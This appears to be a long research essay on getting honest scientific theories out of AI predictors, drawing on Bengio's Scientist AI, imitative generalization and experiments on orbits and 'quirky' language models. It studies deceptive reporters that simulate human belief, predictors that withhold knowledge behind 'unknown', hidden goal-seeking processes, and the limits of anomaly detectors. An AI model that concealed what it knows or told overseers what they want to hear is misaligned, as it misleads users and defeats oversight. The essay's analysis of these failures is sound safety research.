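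Most of the support for this comes from what Bengio and colleagues call semantic anchoring. The same words appear in the latent statement "compound K absorbs light" and in people's claims about compound K, so the most compact solution is to learn one representation for both. That representation also has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, and statements that follow from the claim or contradict it. A different, hidden meaning would need a longer description and would usually not fit all of this evidence.

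The meanings should then extend to new sentences because language is compositional, meaning that a sentence gets its meaning from its parts and how they fit together. A system that understands "compound", "absorbs" and "ultraviolet light" can understand a claim about a compound that no paper mentions. In the interview, Bengio contrasted this with the usual setting for eliciting latent knowledge, where the latent variables have no names and nobody knows where in the network they are.

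Anchoring would probably prevent "absorbs light" from coming to mean something unrelated, such as "is expensive". The careful person is harder to exclude, because someone who affirms a claim will normally also affirm its paraphrases and translations, accept what follows from it, and reject what contradicts it. This reading takes longer to describe, but that may not count much against it, because the Predictor can reuse its existing model of people, just as a simulator could under the penalty on complexity.

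Compositionality extends wrong meanings to new sentences as well as right ones. If the system has learned that the factual format means "a careful person would affirm this", it will misinterpret every new sentence in that format, even if it understands each word perfectly.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a latent statement refers to what it should. They say both assumptions need testing in any actual system.

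### Objections from outside

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong essay about the earlier proposal, expresses doubt that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality, since researchers have tried for decades. The current design partly avoids this objection by using natural language. The essay also argues that training on human text would again produce a system that can play malicious characters. Contextualization responds directly to that worry, but it depends on the system keeping the two formats apart.

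The discussion beneath the essay is more relevant to new theories. A commenter suggests that an AI's causal language should usually match the way people describe similar causes. The essay's author replies that this would produce a "knowledge indexing AI" that could assemble causal ideas people have already written about but couldn't do science. This is too pessimistic, because familiar words can express an unfamiliar theory. "This compound disturbs the assay by glowing" could be a new claim and still be clear. But the more a statement's meaning depends on how people already use its words, the less anchoring it to that usage helps with a concept they don't yet have.

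Wiblin also questioned in the interview whether factual syntax would carry over from the hard sciences to psychology. He could imagine it carrying over well or "completely falling apart". Bengio had explained that the system needs verified facts to learn this syntax. Whether a theorem is true hardly matters for questions about human psychology, but the system can learn from it how to state a property of the world. If the syntax didn't carry over, Bengio expected the system to give probabilities far from 0 and 1.

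This failure would be fairly harmless, since users would see that the system was unsure. One would expect it if factual questions about psychology were unclear to the system. A system that had learned a clear but wrong meaning for them might answer with great confidence.

Wiblin notes in a post introducing the interview that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice, but he doesn't give their arguments. The readers who replied mostly worried that a Scientist AI couldn't compete with systems that act for themselves.

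### Testing for drift

An audience member at the FAR.AI talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. Bengio named the risk that the meanings of latent statements will drift. He had arguments that they shouldn't, but he said he couldn't "completely rule out" this. He suggested devising evaluations to check that the statements still mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean.

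Such a check would catch a system in which "absorbs light" had come to mean "is yellow". It would be much less likely to catch drift towards human opinion, because an ordinary language model also learned what words mean from what people write.

Bengio and colleagues propose inspecting samples of the Explainer's statements and testing small changes in wording. The table shows their tests applied to the drug example, with an assessment of whether a system that had learned the careful person's meaning would pass.

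| Test | Example | Would the careful person's meaning pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual syntax against a communication act | "Compound K works" and "the authors said that compound K works" | Yes, because careful people doubt some published claims |
| Paraphrase and translation | The same claim in French | Yes |
| Entailment and contradiction | "Compound K works" and "compound K has no effect" | Yes, if the careful person is consistent |
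| Factual syntax on subjects that mostly have communication acts | "The authors wanted the drug to work" | Probably, because careful people judge motives too |

These tests are still worth running because they could expose a system that has confused "X is true" with "people say X", which would be a worse and perhaps more common failure. Testing for the careful person requires a different test, in which the testers know the answer and the Predictor has evidence for it, but people relying on the written record would get it wrong.

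A laboratory could create such a case by deleting every description of one kind of assay disturbance from the training data while keeping all the instrument readings, including those the disturbance affected. A careful person with only these records might well say that the drugs with affected readings work. If the Predictor's forecasts for other instruments showed that it had learned to allow for the disturbance, an honest system would give "the drug works" a low probability. The deletion would have to be thorough, since the careful person could learn what was wrong from a single surviving paper.

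Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model, which has already learned from text that wasn't in the two formats. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero also plans to fine-tune existing models, because this is much cheaper, though the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply. A fine-tuned model would start with the meaning "true" has in human writing, where people use it for whatever they believe. If the model failed a test for drift, researchers would have to work out whether the fault came from the Scientist AI's training or from the model they started with.

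Bengio and colleagues argue that their case for safety holds even if a few statements drift from their intended meaning. They say this drift would be dangerous only if the errors combined to hide the same harm, and they expect that to be rare because nothing in training rewards it. Scientists have less room for error. If "compound K lowers the marker" has drifted, the theory of the drug is wrong even if every other statement in the system means what it should.

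## Scoring a theory by the predictions made from it

A developer who isn't sure what a system's statements have come to mean can check whether people can use them. If people read a theory in the ordinary sense of its words and then forecast experiments correctly, the theory must contain real information when read that way. Selecting theories by the accuracy of these forecasts favors convincing but useless theories much less than selecting them by whether people accept them.

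*Imitative generalization* scores a theory by the predictions human readers make from it. The Scientist AI does something similar internally, where the Predictor makes forecasts from statements that the Explainer proposes.

### Searching for a text people can predict with

Christiano and colleagues turn to imitative generalization because gradient descent may learn things that assisted scientists couldn't discover within the same budget. If gradient descent is such an efficient search, people could apply the same kind of search to their own beliefs. Imitative generalization searches over possible changes to those beliefs and keeps the one that lets people, with AI assistance, predict the data best.

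Suppose that a text, Z, describes the change. Each experiment in the data has a description, x, and a result, y. The search looks for the text with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over all the experiments. Prior(Z) is the probability people give the text before they see the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give the actual result if they assumed that the text was true. This is Bayes' rule written in logarithms, with human judgment supplying both terms.

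Nobody could read every candidate text, so the procedure trains models to stand in for the readers:

1. People rate the plausibility of some texts, and a model learns to imitate their ratings.
2. People predict individual results with the help of a text, and another model learns to imitate those predictions.
3. A search procedure uses both models to score a very large number of texts. As it reaches unfamiliar kinds of text, people judge some of those too, so that the models stay accurate.
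4. People take the best text and use it to answer new questions. A model can then learn to imitate these answers as well.

Each judgment concerns a single experiment, so nobody has to take in all the data. The models' task is also easier than that of the vault's reporter, which had to generalize from easy cases to hard ones. Here people do that themselves, guided by the text, and the models only imitate them on the kinds of case that people have already judged.

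Suppose a laboratory has optical and mass spectrometer readings for a set of compounds. Readers see each compound's structure and optical reading, and predict whether the mass spectrometer reading will also be low. The table gives invented scores for three texts in bits, and the lowest total is best. A prior of 1 in 4 adds 2 bits to a text's total. The less probable readers thought a result was, the more bits it adds.

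| Text | Bits for the prior | Bits per compound | Total, 10 compounds | Total, 100 compounds | Total, 1,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A low optical reading usually means that the drug works" | 2 | 0.6 | 8 | 62 | 602 |
| "Compounds with this ring absorb light, so ignore their optical readings" | 20 | 0.3 | 23 | 50 | 320 |
| Rules for calculating the reading from four unfamiliar quantities, q₁ to q₄ | 80 | 0.15 | 81.5 | 95 | 230 |

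The familiar theory wins with ten compounds because readers find it plausible, but the theory about light absorption wins with a hundred, even though readers initially thought it about 260,000 times less probable. A reporter selected for writing theories that readers accept might never have proposed the one about light absorption.

In imitative generalization, forecasts come from a single text that has to serve for every experiment, and its readers don't see the predictor's forecasts. A human simulator therefore can't succeed by explaining those forecasts after the fact, as it could under the contest proposal to reward helpful reports. The method also differs from asking a network for a forecast and an explanation, then penalizing explanations that look suspicious, because nothing in that arrangement ties the explanation to the forecast.

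This also defeats the simulator that copies the best-informed scientists the budget allows. If the search finds knowledge those scientists would have missed, a person can use it to add training cases that the simulator gets wrong.

Strictly speaking, though, the text is a theory for a new predictor, made up of the readers and what they have read. It may have little to do with why the laboratory's original network makes its predictions. That wouldn't matter if the readers forecast as well as the network, because the laboratory could stop using the network. If the network is much better, the laboratory will probably keep using it, and nobody will have a theory that explains its predictions.

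### Long texts and annotated networks

Christiano and colleagues call the method even more speculative than using AI assistants to do science. One difficulty is the search, since gradient descent can't change a text in small, smooth steps. Developers could instead have people propose changes to a text, train a model to imitate their proposals, and search among the model's proposals.

A text containing everything a large network knows might also be too long for anyone to read, perhaps trillions of words. AI assistants could instead argue about what the text implies for one experiment, quoting short passages, and a person would judge the argument. This works only to the extent that such arguments lead the person to the right prediction.

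Some knowledge may be too awkward to put into words. A chemist can recognise a family of compounds much faster from a drawing than from a written description of every bond. One variant therefore lets Z include a neural network, together with notes on what its parts do, such as "this unit detects light absorption". Readers would run the network and use the notes to interpret it.

The network makes the same forecasts whatever is in the notes. If the "absorption" unit actually detects which supplier made the compound, the note about absorption is false, but the predicted readings are just as accurate. Only the prior can penalize the false note, and it relies on people judging that the note doesn't fit the connections inside the network. For example, they might notice that the unit ignores the part of the molecule that absorbs light. If they can't follow the connections, they will choose the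 notes that sound plausible and so select a human simulator.

### Ontology mismatch

In the table, the third text ranks first once the laboratory has more than 400 compounds. Readers can follow its rules, calculate the four quantities and predict the spectrometer's reading better than with either of the other texts. But the text doesn't mention drugs that work or compounds that absorb light, so readers can't use it to decide whether to give the drug to a patient.

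Christiano and colleagues had hoped that the search would leave familiar concepts unchanged. People might learn from it how transistors behave, for instance, while "diamond" and "robber" kept their meanings. But in the worst case, the best model contains none of the familiar concepts, and people can use it to label only the observations. The model might also keep the old words but change what they refer to, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. For example, a text could use "absorption" to mean q₂ just because the two are correlated in this laboratory's compounds.

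The obvious examples of an ontology mismatch come from physics, such as a predictor that models a room as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this picture helpful but don't expect such cases to be common. They also think human science would work unusually well in such a case, because scientists could work out how the new structures produce the old ones.

A mismatch can also go the other way. An AI might forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any one person believes. The paper treats as most worrying a model that is just a mess, rather than one that works at a level above or below human concepts. Its example is large language models, in which researchers recognise some of the computations but can't make sense of many others. These models might become harder to understand as they improve.

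Even then, people wouldn't have to rediscover everything the model knows, because they could study the model itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe and enough computing power to run it and watch ourselves walking around. Working out the program's rules by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to everyday things might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone had found it.

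That may be true of many models. But the authors want a procedure that works for *any* model, and they don't have one. Without it, people have an excellent model and no reliable way to question it. If they train a reporter to answer questions about it, they may get a human simulator. The authors call the task of finding the right match *ontology identification*, and in 2021 they couldn't say whether it made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

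Unfamiliar concepts are less of a problem in science than in the vault example. Medicine gained a great deal from dropping the concept of miasma, and chemists with enough time might come to prefer q₁ through q₄ to their old concepts. But they would still want to know which patients will recover, so they would need rules for answering that question from the new quantities.

The score can't reliably select those rules. The text already predicts the spectrometer readings without them, so adding them doesn't improve any prediction of the data. A correct set of rules and a merely believable one would get the same prediction score, and the choice between them would depend on what people find plausible. Records of which patients recovered would help, because the rules could then be tested against them. For a latent variable with no such records, the human-simulator problem is unchanged.

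An exchange in the comments on *notes on learning the prior*, an essay that uses another name for imitative generalization, reaches a related conclusion about safety. Readable knowledge may be good enough that anything else the model can see makes a difference smaller than the safety margin. If not, developers need something like a solution to eliciting latent knowledge so that they can restrict the model to acting on what people can interpret. Imitative generalization may therefore depend on solving the problem it was meant to get around.

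### How the Explainer's statements enter a forecast

Bengio and colleagues require the Scientist AI's theories to consist of statements in natural language, mathematics or code, to avoid a text made of unexplained quantities. The Explainer chooses a few statements that bear on a question. It can also arrange them in a chain or a diagram, so that the probability of each depends on those before it.

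Write x for the context, y for the claim in question, and z₁, z₂ and so on for the proposed statements. The Predictor, Q, gives a probability for each statement, and the system uses those probabilities to draw a value of true or false for each one. Q then gives the probability of y if the statements have those values. The system repeats this with other draws, and often with other statements, and averages the results:

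Q(y | x) ≈ average of Q(y | x, z₁, z₂, …)

The exact answer would require summing over every statement that might be relevant, and there are far too many. A small sample is informative if the statements are well chosen. Bengio and colleagues compare such a sample to a proof sketch. Someone unsure whether a conjecture follows from the axioms may become much more confident after seeing the main steps, even though each step still needs checking.

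Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a separate, neutral part of the system judges whether its statements are true. They draw on the theory of proof systems, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier can benefit from the advice of a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison supports separating these roles, but a verifier in that theory follows rules that everyone knows, whereas the Predictor is a trained neural network, and the question is whether its judgments are honest.

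The average can also hide a disagreement between theories. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the past data equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. If it gave even odds to "the drug works" and "assay disturbance", it would forecast a spectrometer reading of 80, although one theory implies 60 and the other 100. A laboratory would learn more from the two forecasts, which show that it should use the spectrometer to tell the theories apart.

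### Three statements that cannot all be right

Training is supposed to minimize an objective, J, that equals zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query. The posterior obeys the laws of probability, so if the Predictor's answers break those laws, they can't all match it, and J must be above zero. Bengio and colleagues conclude that training penalizes a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion.

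Here is an invented example. The Predictor has learned from similar compounds and gives a probability of only 0.14 that the mass spectrometer will read below 80 for compound K. The Explainer proposes a chain of three statements, and the Predictor gives them these probabilities:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| A: Compound K does not absorb light | 0.90 |
| B: Compound K lowers the marker | 0.95 if A is true, 0.05 if A is false |
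| C: The mass spectrometer will read below 80 | 0.95 if B is true, 0.05 if B is false |

A reviewer could read down the list without objecting to anything. If the compound doesn't absorb light, the fall in the optical reading probably comes from the marker, and a lower marker should show up on the spectrometer. But the probabilities imply that

P(B) = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

P(C) = 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.05 ≈ 0.82

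The Predictor's own forecast for C is 0.14, so these probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues state what J has to achieve but don't give a formula for it. If J used the squared difference, this conflict would add (0.82 − 0.14)², or about 0.46.

Training can remove the conflict in several ways:

| Change | P(B) | P(C) | Effect on other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A from 0.90 to 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | Agrees with the data on similar compounds, which absorb light |
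| Raise the forecast for C from 0.14 to 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 | Makes forecasts for similar compounds worse |
| Give C a probability of 0.14 whether or not B is true | 0.86 | 0.14 | Conflicts with the data on drugs that really lower the marker |

The first change, which is the honest one, leaves "compound K lowers the marker" with a probability of about 0.10, so the written theory becomes "assay disturbance".

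The last change would suit a human simulator best. It removes the contradiction among the three statements by making the forecast independent of the theory, so "the drug works" stays at 0.86 and the forecast stays at 0.14. Data on other compounds prevent this. If many drugs are known to lower the marker, and the spectrometer reads low for nearly all of them, the Predictor can't drop the connection between the marker and the reading without forecasting those readings badly.

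It could still make an exception for compound K, just as a reporter could save a false theory by claiming that the compound inflates other instruments' readings. The prior would penalize the exception, but only as much as its length and oddity warrant. The penalty is therefore strongest where many independent facts bear on a claim. In a new field with one instrument and few settled cases, an explanation that adds nothing to the predictions could survive quite easily.

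The choice of training questions also matters. Bengio and colleagues define J as a weighted average over queries and require a minimum total weight for safety-related ones. Training for honest theories would need a similar minimum for questions that connect a theory's claims to its forecasts. Otherwise the conflict between 0.82 and 0.14 might contribute too little to the objective to change anything.

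A theory that leaves something out doesn't contradict itself. Suppose the Explainer proposes only B, and the Predictor gives B a probability of 0.10 and C a probability of 0.14. These probabilities are consistent and honestly reported, but the reader can't learn from them that the compound absorbs light. Requirement 4.6 covers only claims that somebody has made, so it doesn't help if nobody has suggested absorption.

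### Beliefs that stay inside the network

Bengio and colleagues claim only that their design captures the part of the system's beliefs that it can put into words. They worry that the rest could include a hidden process that pursues a goal while producing coherent explanations. They argue that such a process would have to either show up in the explanations or keep making coordinated errors in its predictions about harm, which the objective penalizes. This is a reasonable reply for a process that steers events, but a theory can be incomplete even when there is no such process.

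For instance, the Predictor might sort compounds by q₁ to q₄ without having a sentence that describes any of them. Its direct forecasts, which don't have to go through the Explainer, would be excellent. Its statements about absorption would be incomplete but consistent with those forecasts, so they would give safety checks nothing to flag. The laboratory would not receive the theory that made the forecasts so good.

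Imitative generalization can have the same mismatch, but its strange quantities end up in the text, so readers know there is something they can't interpret and can start working on it. In the Scientist AI, the quantities stay in the weights and the text looks perfectly readable.

### True, false or unknown

If a system can't or won't answer honestly, it may be better for it not to answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the Predictor as a *confidence classifier*, which answers "true" if the probability is close enough to 1, "false" if close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise.

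They most want to avoid a confident answer that the posterior doesn't support. They define this failure using a number ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails on a query if it gives a probability above 0.95 while the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 while the posterior is above 0.10. A series of Predictors has *epistemic caution* if, for every ρ, the share of queries with this failure falls to zero as training continues.

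A Predictor that assigned a probability of 0.5 to every statement would never fail the test of epistemic caution, but it would be useless. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require an accurate Predictor to approach the posterior and to interpret statements as people intend them.

In his FAR.AI talk, Bengio described a worst case in which the system withholds its further deductions and answers "unknown" wherever people couldn't have worked out the answer. He concluded that users could trust a confident answer but couldn't tell what an "unknown" conceals.

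Bengio and colleagues write that the Predictor might implicitly "know" deductions, in its hidden layers for example, without ever revealing them, and that this doesn't violate epistemic caution as they define it.

### What has to hold before a confident answer is safe to believe

Bengio's assurance holds in the limit, as data and computation increase. More computation brings the Predictor closer to the posterior for the data it has, and more data brings that posterior closer to the one that unlimited observation would give. For more data to have this effect, Bengio and colleagues require that at least one correct causal model has a prior probability above zero, and that the data keep revealing whatever observations could reveal about the world's causal structure.

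The proof of epistemic caution is short. With ρ = 0.1, every failure involves a gap of more than 0.05 between the Predictor and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare among the queries users ask, so failures do too. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the Predictor approaches the posterior. That assumption already excludes a human simulator, which settles on something other than the posterior for facts nobody observes. The argument for honesty has to come from the training objective and from the way statements get their meaning. The proof shows that a system that is honest, in the sense of approaching the posterior, will rarely be overconfident.

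"Rarely" refers to an average over queries. Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on unusual queries, and compare this to an established theory that fails when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested. Suppose one query in 10,000 concerns a mechanism that no one has described. A Predictor that was confidently wrong on all of those queries and no others would have a failure rate of 0.01 per cent. Further training should eventually reduce that rate, but a laboratory couldn't tell from the average alone that all the failures were in the part of science it cared about.

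Nor does the assurance cover a posterior that is itself wrong, for example because the data contain no trace of a disturbance.

Most scientific claims never reach a probability near 0 or 1, so the system would have to give a range for their posteriors, such as 0.90 to 0.95. The range has to allow for the Predictor's error. If the Predictor gives 0.93 and is never off by more than 0.01, the posterior must lie between 0.92 and 0.94, so it is true that the posterior is between 0.90 and 0.95. If the error could be 0.04, the posterior could be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.97, and the system shouldn't assert the range. Developers would need to know how large the error is, and the paper leaves measuring it to future work.

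### What silence is worth

An answer of "unknown" is often good enough for a safety check, because someone who asks whether an action will cause serious harm can refuse to go ahead unless the system confidently puts the risk below a threshold. Bengio makes this argument in his talk, and it is a good one where doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that their analysis assumes this, and that cases where withholding an answer carries its own risk need separate treatment. For example, a doctor with a dying patient may not have a safe option.

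Science is different because the laboratory wants to know what the system has worked out. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the safety case, LawZero expects the Scientist AI to propose hypotheses and help researchers make discoveries in fields such as medicine and climate change. A system that reports only what people could have deduced would still be useful, because it could check thousands of published claims against one another and find consequences that nobody had had time to work out. But it would not report the discoveries that only the Predictor had made.

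Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds that give low optical readings. People could explain 900 of the readings from existing records. Of the other 100 compounds, 90 disturb the assay by glowing in a way that nobody has described, and 10 actually lower the marker. The Predictor can distinguish the two groups, but it answers "unknown" for all 100. Used as a safety check, these answers keep 90 useless drugs away from patients but also withhold 10 good ones. They don't advance the science, because the laboratory still has 100 unexplained readings and no indication that the glow exists.

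The consistency constraints should limit this silence somewhat. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.02 that the spectrometer will read below 80, and a probability of 0.95 that it will do so if the drug works. Then the probability that the drug works can't be more than 0.02 / 0.95, or about 0.021, so a consistent Predictor has to label "the drug works" as "false", not "unknown". But the Predictor doesn't have to include the glow, because its forecast can be right without any statement about why the optical reading fell.

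If the system confidently predicts what every instrument will show but answers "unknown" when asked for the cause, it may have knowledge that it isn't stating. A laboratory could list the compounds for which this happens and study those first, though researchers would still have to find the theory themselves. This works only if the system answers "unknown". In the worst case, where it confidently repeats what careful people would conclude, it will answer "the drug works" for some of the 90 compounds, and the laboratory will have no reason to list them.

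The same difference between safety and science limits how useful the paper's main theorem is for science. Theorem 5.26 of Bengio and colleagues bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, even after a guardrail has filtered them, raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers. The chance is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. Nobody can calculate either number directly, and LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument that R is small applies to harms that need many coordinated errors,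 such as helping a system escape human oversight, because a random Predictor would almost never make all those errors together. A false theory of one drug needs only a few errors. A Predictor that reported what reviewers believe could make such errors in every field and still not count as dangerous, unless the errors added up to the specified harm.

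## What experiments show

Researchers can grade a reporter only if they know what its predictor has learned. The easiest subjects to start with are therefore those whose true theory is well known, and several groups have chosen planetary orbits.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to forecast where each planet would be next. On solar systems outside its training data, the network's R² was above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a forecast accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

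Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output the size of the force. They then summarized its outputs with *symbolic regression*, a search through possible formulas. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times from the outputs of a simple comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the wrong formulas.

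The researchers conclude that the network had learned a patchwork of rules instead of one law. They found a similar result with a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When it reconstructed the board incorrectly, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept the information it needed to predict moves but lost other details of the board.

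Nobody asked the network for a theory, so this experiment doesn't test translation or simulation. It does show that a true theory could still mislead. If a reporter attached to the orbit network wrote down Newton's law, physicists would approve it, but the law wouldn't explain the network's forecasts. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each solar system, a model received 450 positions and 10 of the forces, with no hint that these numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although all three models could have recited Newton's law.

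### The same orbits, two theories

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the theory inside the network, which is more direct than fine-tuning it for a new task to find out how it did the old one. They blame part of the earlier failure on Vafa and colleagues' dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, since the network never fully learned which bins were neighbours. Their networks took the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to correct small errors before they built up.

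Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions a network received as input. They used linear probes to test how accurately its internal values encoded Newton's forces and the dimensions of Kepler's ellipses.

| Past positions available | Fit to Newton's forces (R²) | Fit to Kepler's ellipses (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given two positions has to work out the next step from the local motion, which Newton's law describes. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve. The ellipse is a less fundamental theory than Newton's law, but it forecasts better because noise in a few positions hardly changes an ellipse fitted to a hundred.

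An honest reporter for the long-memory network would write that planets move in ellipses. A human simulator trained on physicists' approval would probably write Newton's law for both networks. The pair would therefore be a good test for a reporter, but Liu and colleagues didn't attach one. They note that their probes work only for someone who already knows what to look for, and suggest adding an "interpreter" network to find the laws unaided. The interpreter would be a reporter, so its developers would have to decide how to train it.

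The figures of about 0.9 also need careful interpretation, because each network contains a rough version of the theory it apparently doesn't use. Finding a quantity inside a predictor with a probe therefore doesn't show that the forecasts depend on it. To show that, researchers have to change the quantity and see whether the forecast changes.

### An equation from inside a network

Four years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had extracted a law from a trained predictor. They trained a network on 30 years of data from the real solar system, covering the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. One component of the network calculated an interaction for each pair of bodies. After training, they fitted a formula to that component's outputs and obtained Newton's law of gravitation. The network had also learned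 the bodies' relative masses without being given them, and refitting those masses with the formula gave a nearly perfect match.

This was translation, because the formula came from the predictor's internal calculations and its score didn't depend on anyone's approval. It worked because Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, which left one obvious place where the force would be represented. In an ordinary network, most of the work would be finding that place.

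The formula also forecast the orbits far more accurately than the network it came from. The researchers attribute this to the search's strong bias toward simple formulas, which smoothed out the network's errors. The added accuracy is useful for astronomy, but it means the formula isn't an exact account of the network. A reviewer who compared the two sets of forecasts, as in the drug example, would find a mismatch even though nobody had tailored the formula to please people.

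### Programs that make the forecast themselves

The Neural Theorizer produces its forecasts by running its theory, so there is no gap between the two. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) show the system pairs of observations, one from before a change and one from after. For each pair, the system infers a short program built from operations it has learned, then runs that program to produce the second observation. It is never given the true programs or any description of them.

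In one test world, an object moves around a grid by hidden steps up, down, left and right. Training covered sequences of up to three steps. To check whether an inferred program was a real rule, Baek and colleagues applied it to a different starting position. When training included two thirds of the possible sequences, the programs transferred correctly for 96 per cent of the sequences left out of training and 93 per cent of longer sequences of up to eight steps.

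A rival system stored each explanation as a list of numbers. It reproduced 93 per cent of the new pairs it was explaining, but its explanations almost never transferred to other starting positions. The numbers encoded the answer, not the rule that produced it. A written theory can fail in the same way, so it should have to predict cases its author hasn't seen.

The system also penalizes long programs. Each extra step multiplies the program's error by a fixed factor, and training chooses the length with the lowest result. When Baek and colleagues raised this factor to 1.2, transfer to new sequences fell from 98 to 16 per cent. The system had started to store whole sequences, such as "left, then down", as single operations, which kept its programs short but made them transfer poorly. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a complexity penalty, but it penalizes the length of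 the theory, not the size of a reporter.

The system didn't always find the right theory even when it had the right concepts. In an arithmetic task, it had to explain how 73 became 273,750 through multiplications by 2, 3, 5 or 7 (the answer is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2). On problems longer than those in training, its first attempts succeeded about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent when it sampled 1,024 programs and took a majority vote. The Scientist AI's Explainer could have the same trouble, because it must also find a good combination of statements among a great many.

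The experiment has no separate reporter, so it tests neither translation nor simulation. But its operations are numbered symbols, which Baek and colleagues say are not guaranteed to match human concepts. Anyone can see that symbol 17 means "left" in a grid world, but in biology somebody would have to train a reporter to describe what a symbol means.

### Language models and fallible labels

Experiments on language models include judges but usually don't involve a theory. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. A strong model that learned to predict its teacher's labels would be a simulator, while one that used the labels as a hint to report its own knowledge would be closer to a translator. According to the summary in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the strong models avoided some of their teachers' errors but not all. They did better after some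 unsupervised training related to the task, which suggests that a concept is easier to draw out when it is already prominent in the model.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and colleagues (2024) as evidence that training on human feedback can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. A human simulator would behave this way, but so would a model that didn't know the right answer and had only learned to argue better. The result therefore shows that rewards from fallible judges can encourage persuasiveness, but it doesn't show that the models were withholding anything.

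One response is to do without human judges. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for a set of logically consistent labels, each of which the model can predict from the others. On a task chosen because pretrained models do it much better than people, five annotators answered 60 per cent correctly. The algorithm reached 80 per cent, as good as training on the correct labels. Simulating those annotators couldn't produce that score, so the result is fair evidence of translation for single answers.

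The same work includes a task designed to make the method fail. The researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method failed, as expected, because that preference was not prominent in the model.

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when another feature of the data is more prominent than truth. In one data set, every political statement had a factual rating and an unrelated political leaning. In another, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a maths problem. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. They also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether a method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. No method was reliable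 on these tests or on training sets that contained almost only one kind of example. Combining several methods helped somewhat.

Canavan and colleagues list human belief among the features that may be more prominent than truth. It is probably the most important of these for scientific theories, since a whole field can share a mistake.

### Quirky models, revisited

Mallen and colleagues made 96 "quirky" models, truthful for "Alice" but not for "Bob", from 8 base models and 12 sets of questions. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The best probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance when trained only on easy questions, and 89 per cent when trained on questions of every difficulty.

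Mallen and colleagues also tried a probe trained for consistency instead of on labels. Training penalizes the probe unless the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1, though a few labels are still needed to determine which end of its scale means "true". On Bob's hard questions, the probe recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on every context together. Bob's wrong rule is as consistent as the truth, so training for consistency alone does not favour either one. This check was very weak because it used only one relation between two statements, but the result is still some evidence against relying on consistency checks alone.

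The same researchers built an anomaly detector, which flags cases where a model's internal state looks unusual. Given one of Alice's hard questions and one of Bob's, it ranked Bob's as more suspicious 95 per cent of the time. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were only responding to the absence of the name "Alice". They repeated the experiment with 16 names of each type and tested the detectors on names they hadn't been trained on. Detection got worse or stayed the same on every data set but one, and no detector worked for all models and tasks.

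That criticism weakens the anomaly results much more than the probe results, because a detector can identify the speaker from the name, while a probe has to classify a particular sum as right or wrong. The quirky models test translation but not human simulation, because Bob's errors follow arbitrary rules and don't reflect anyone's honest opinion.

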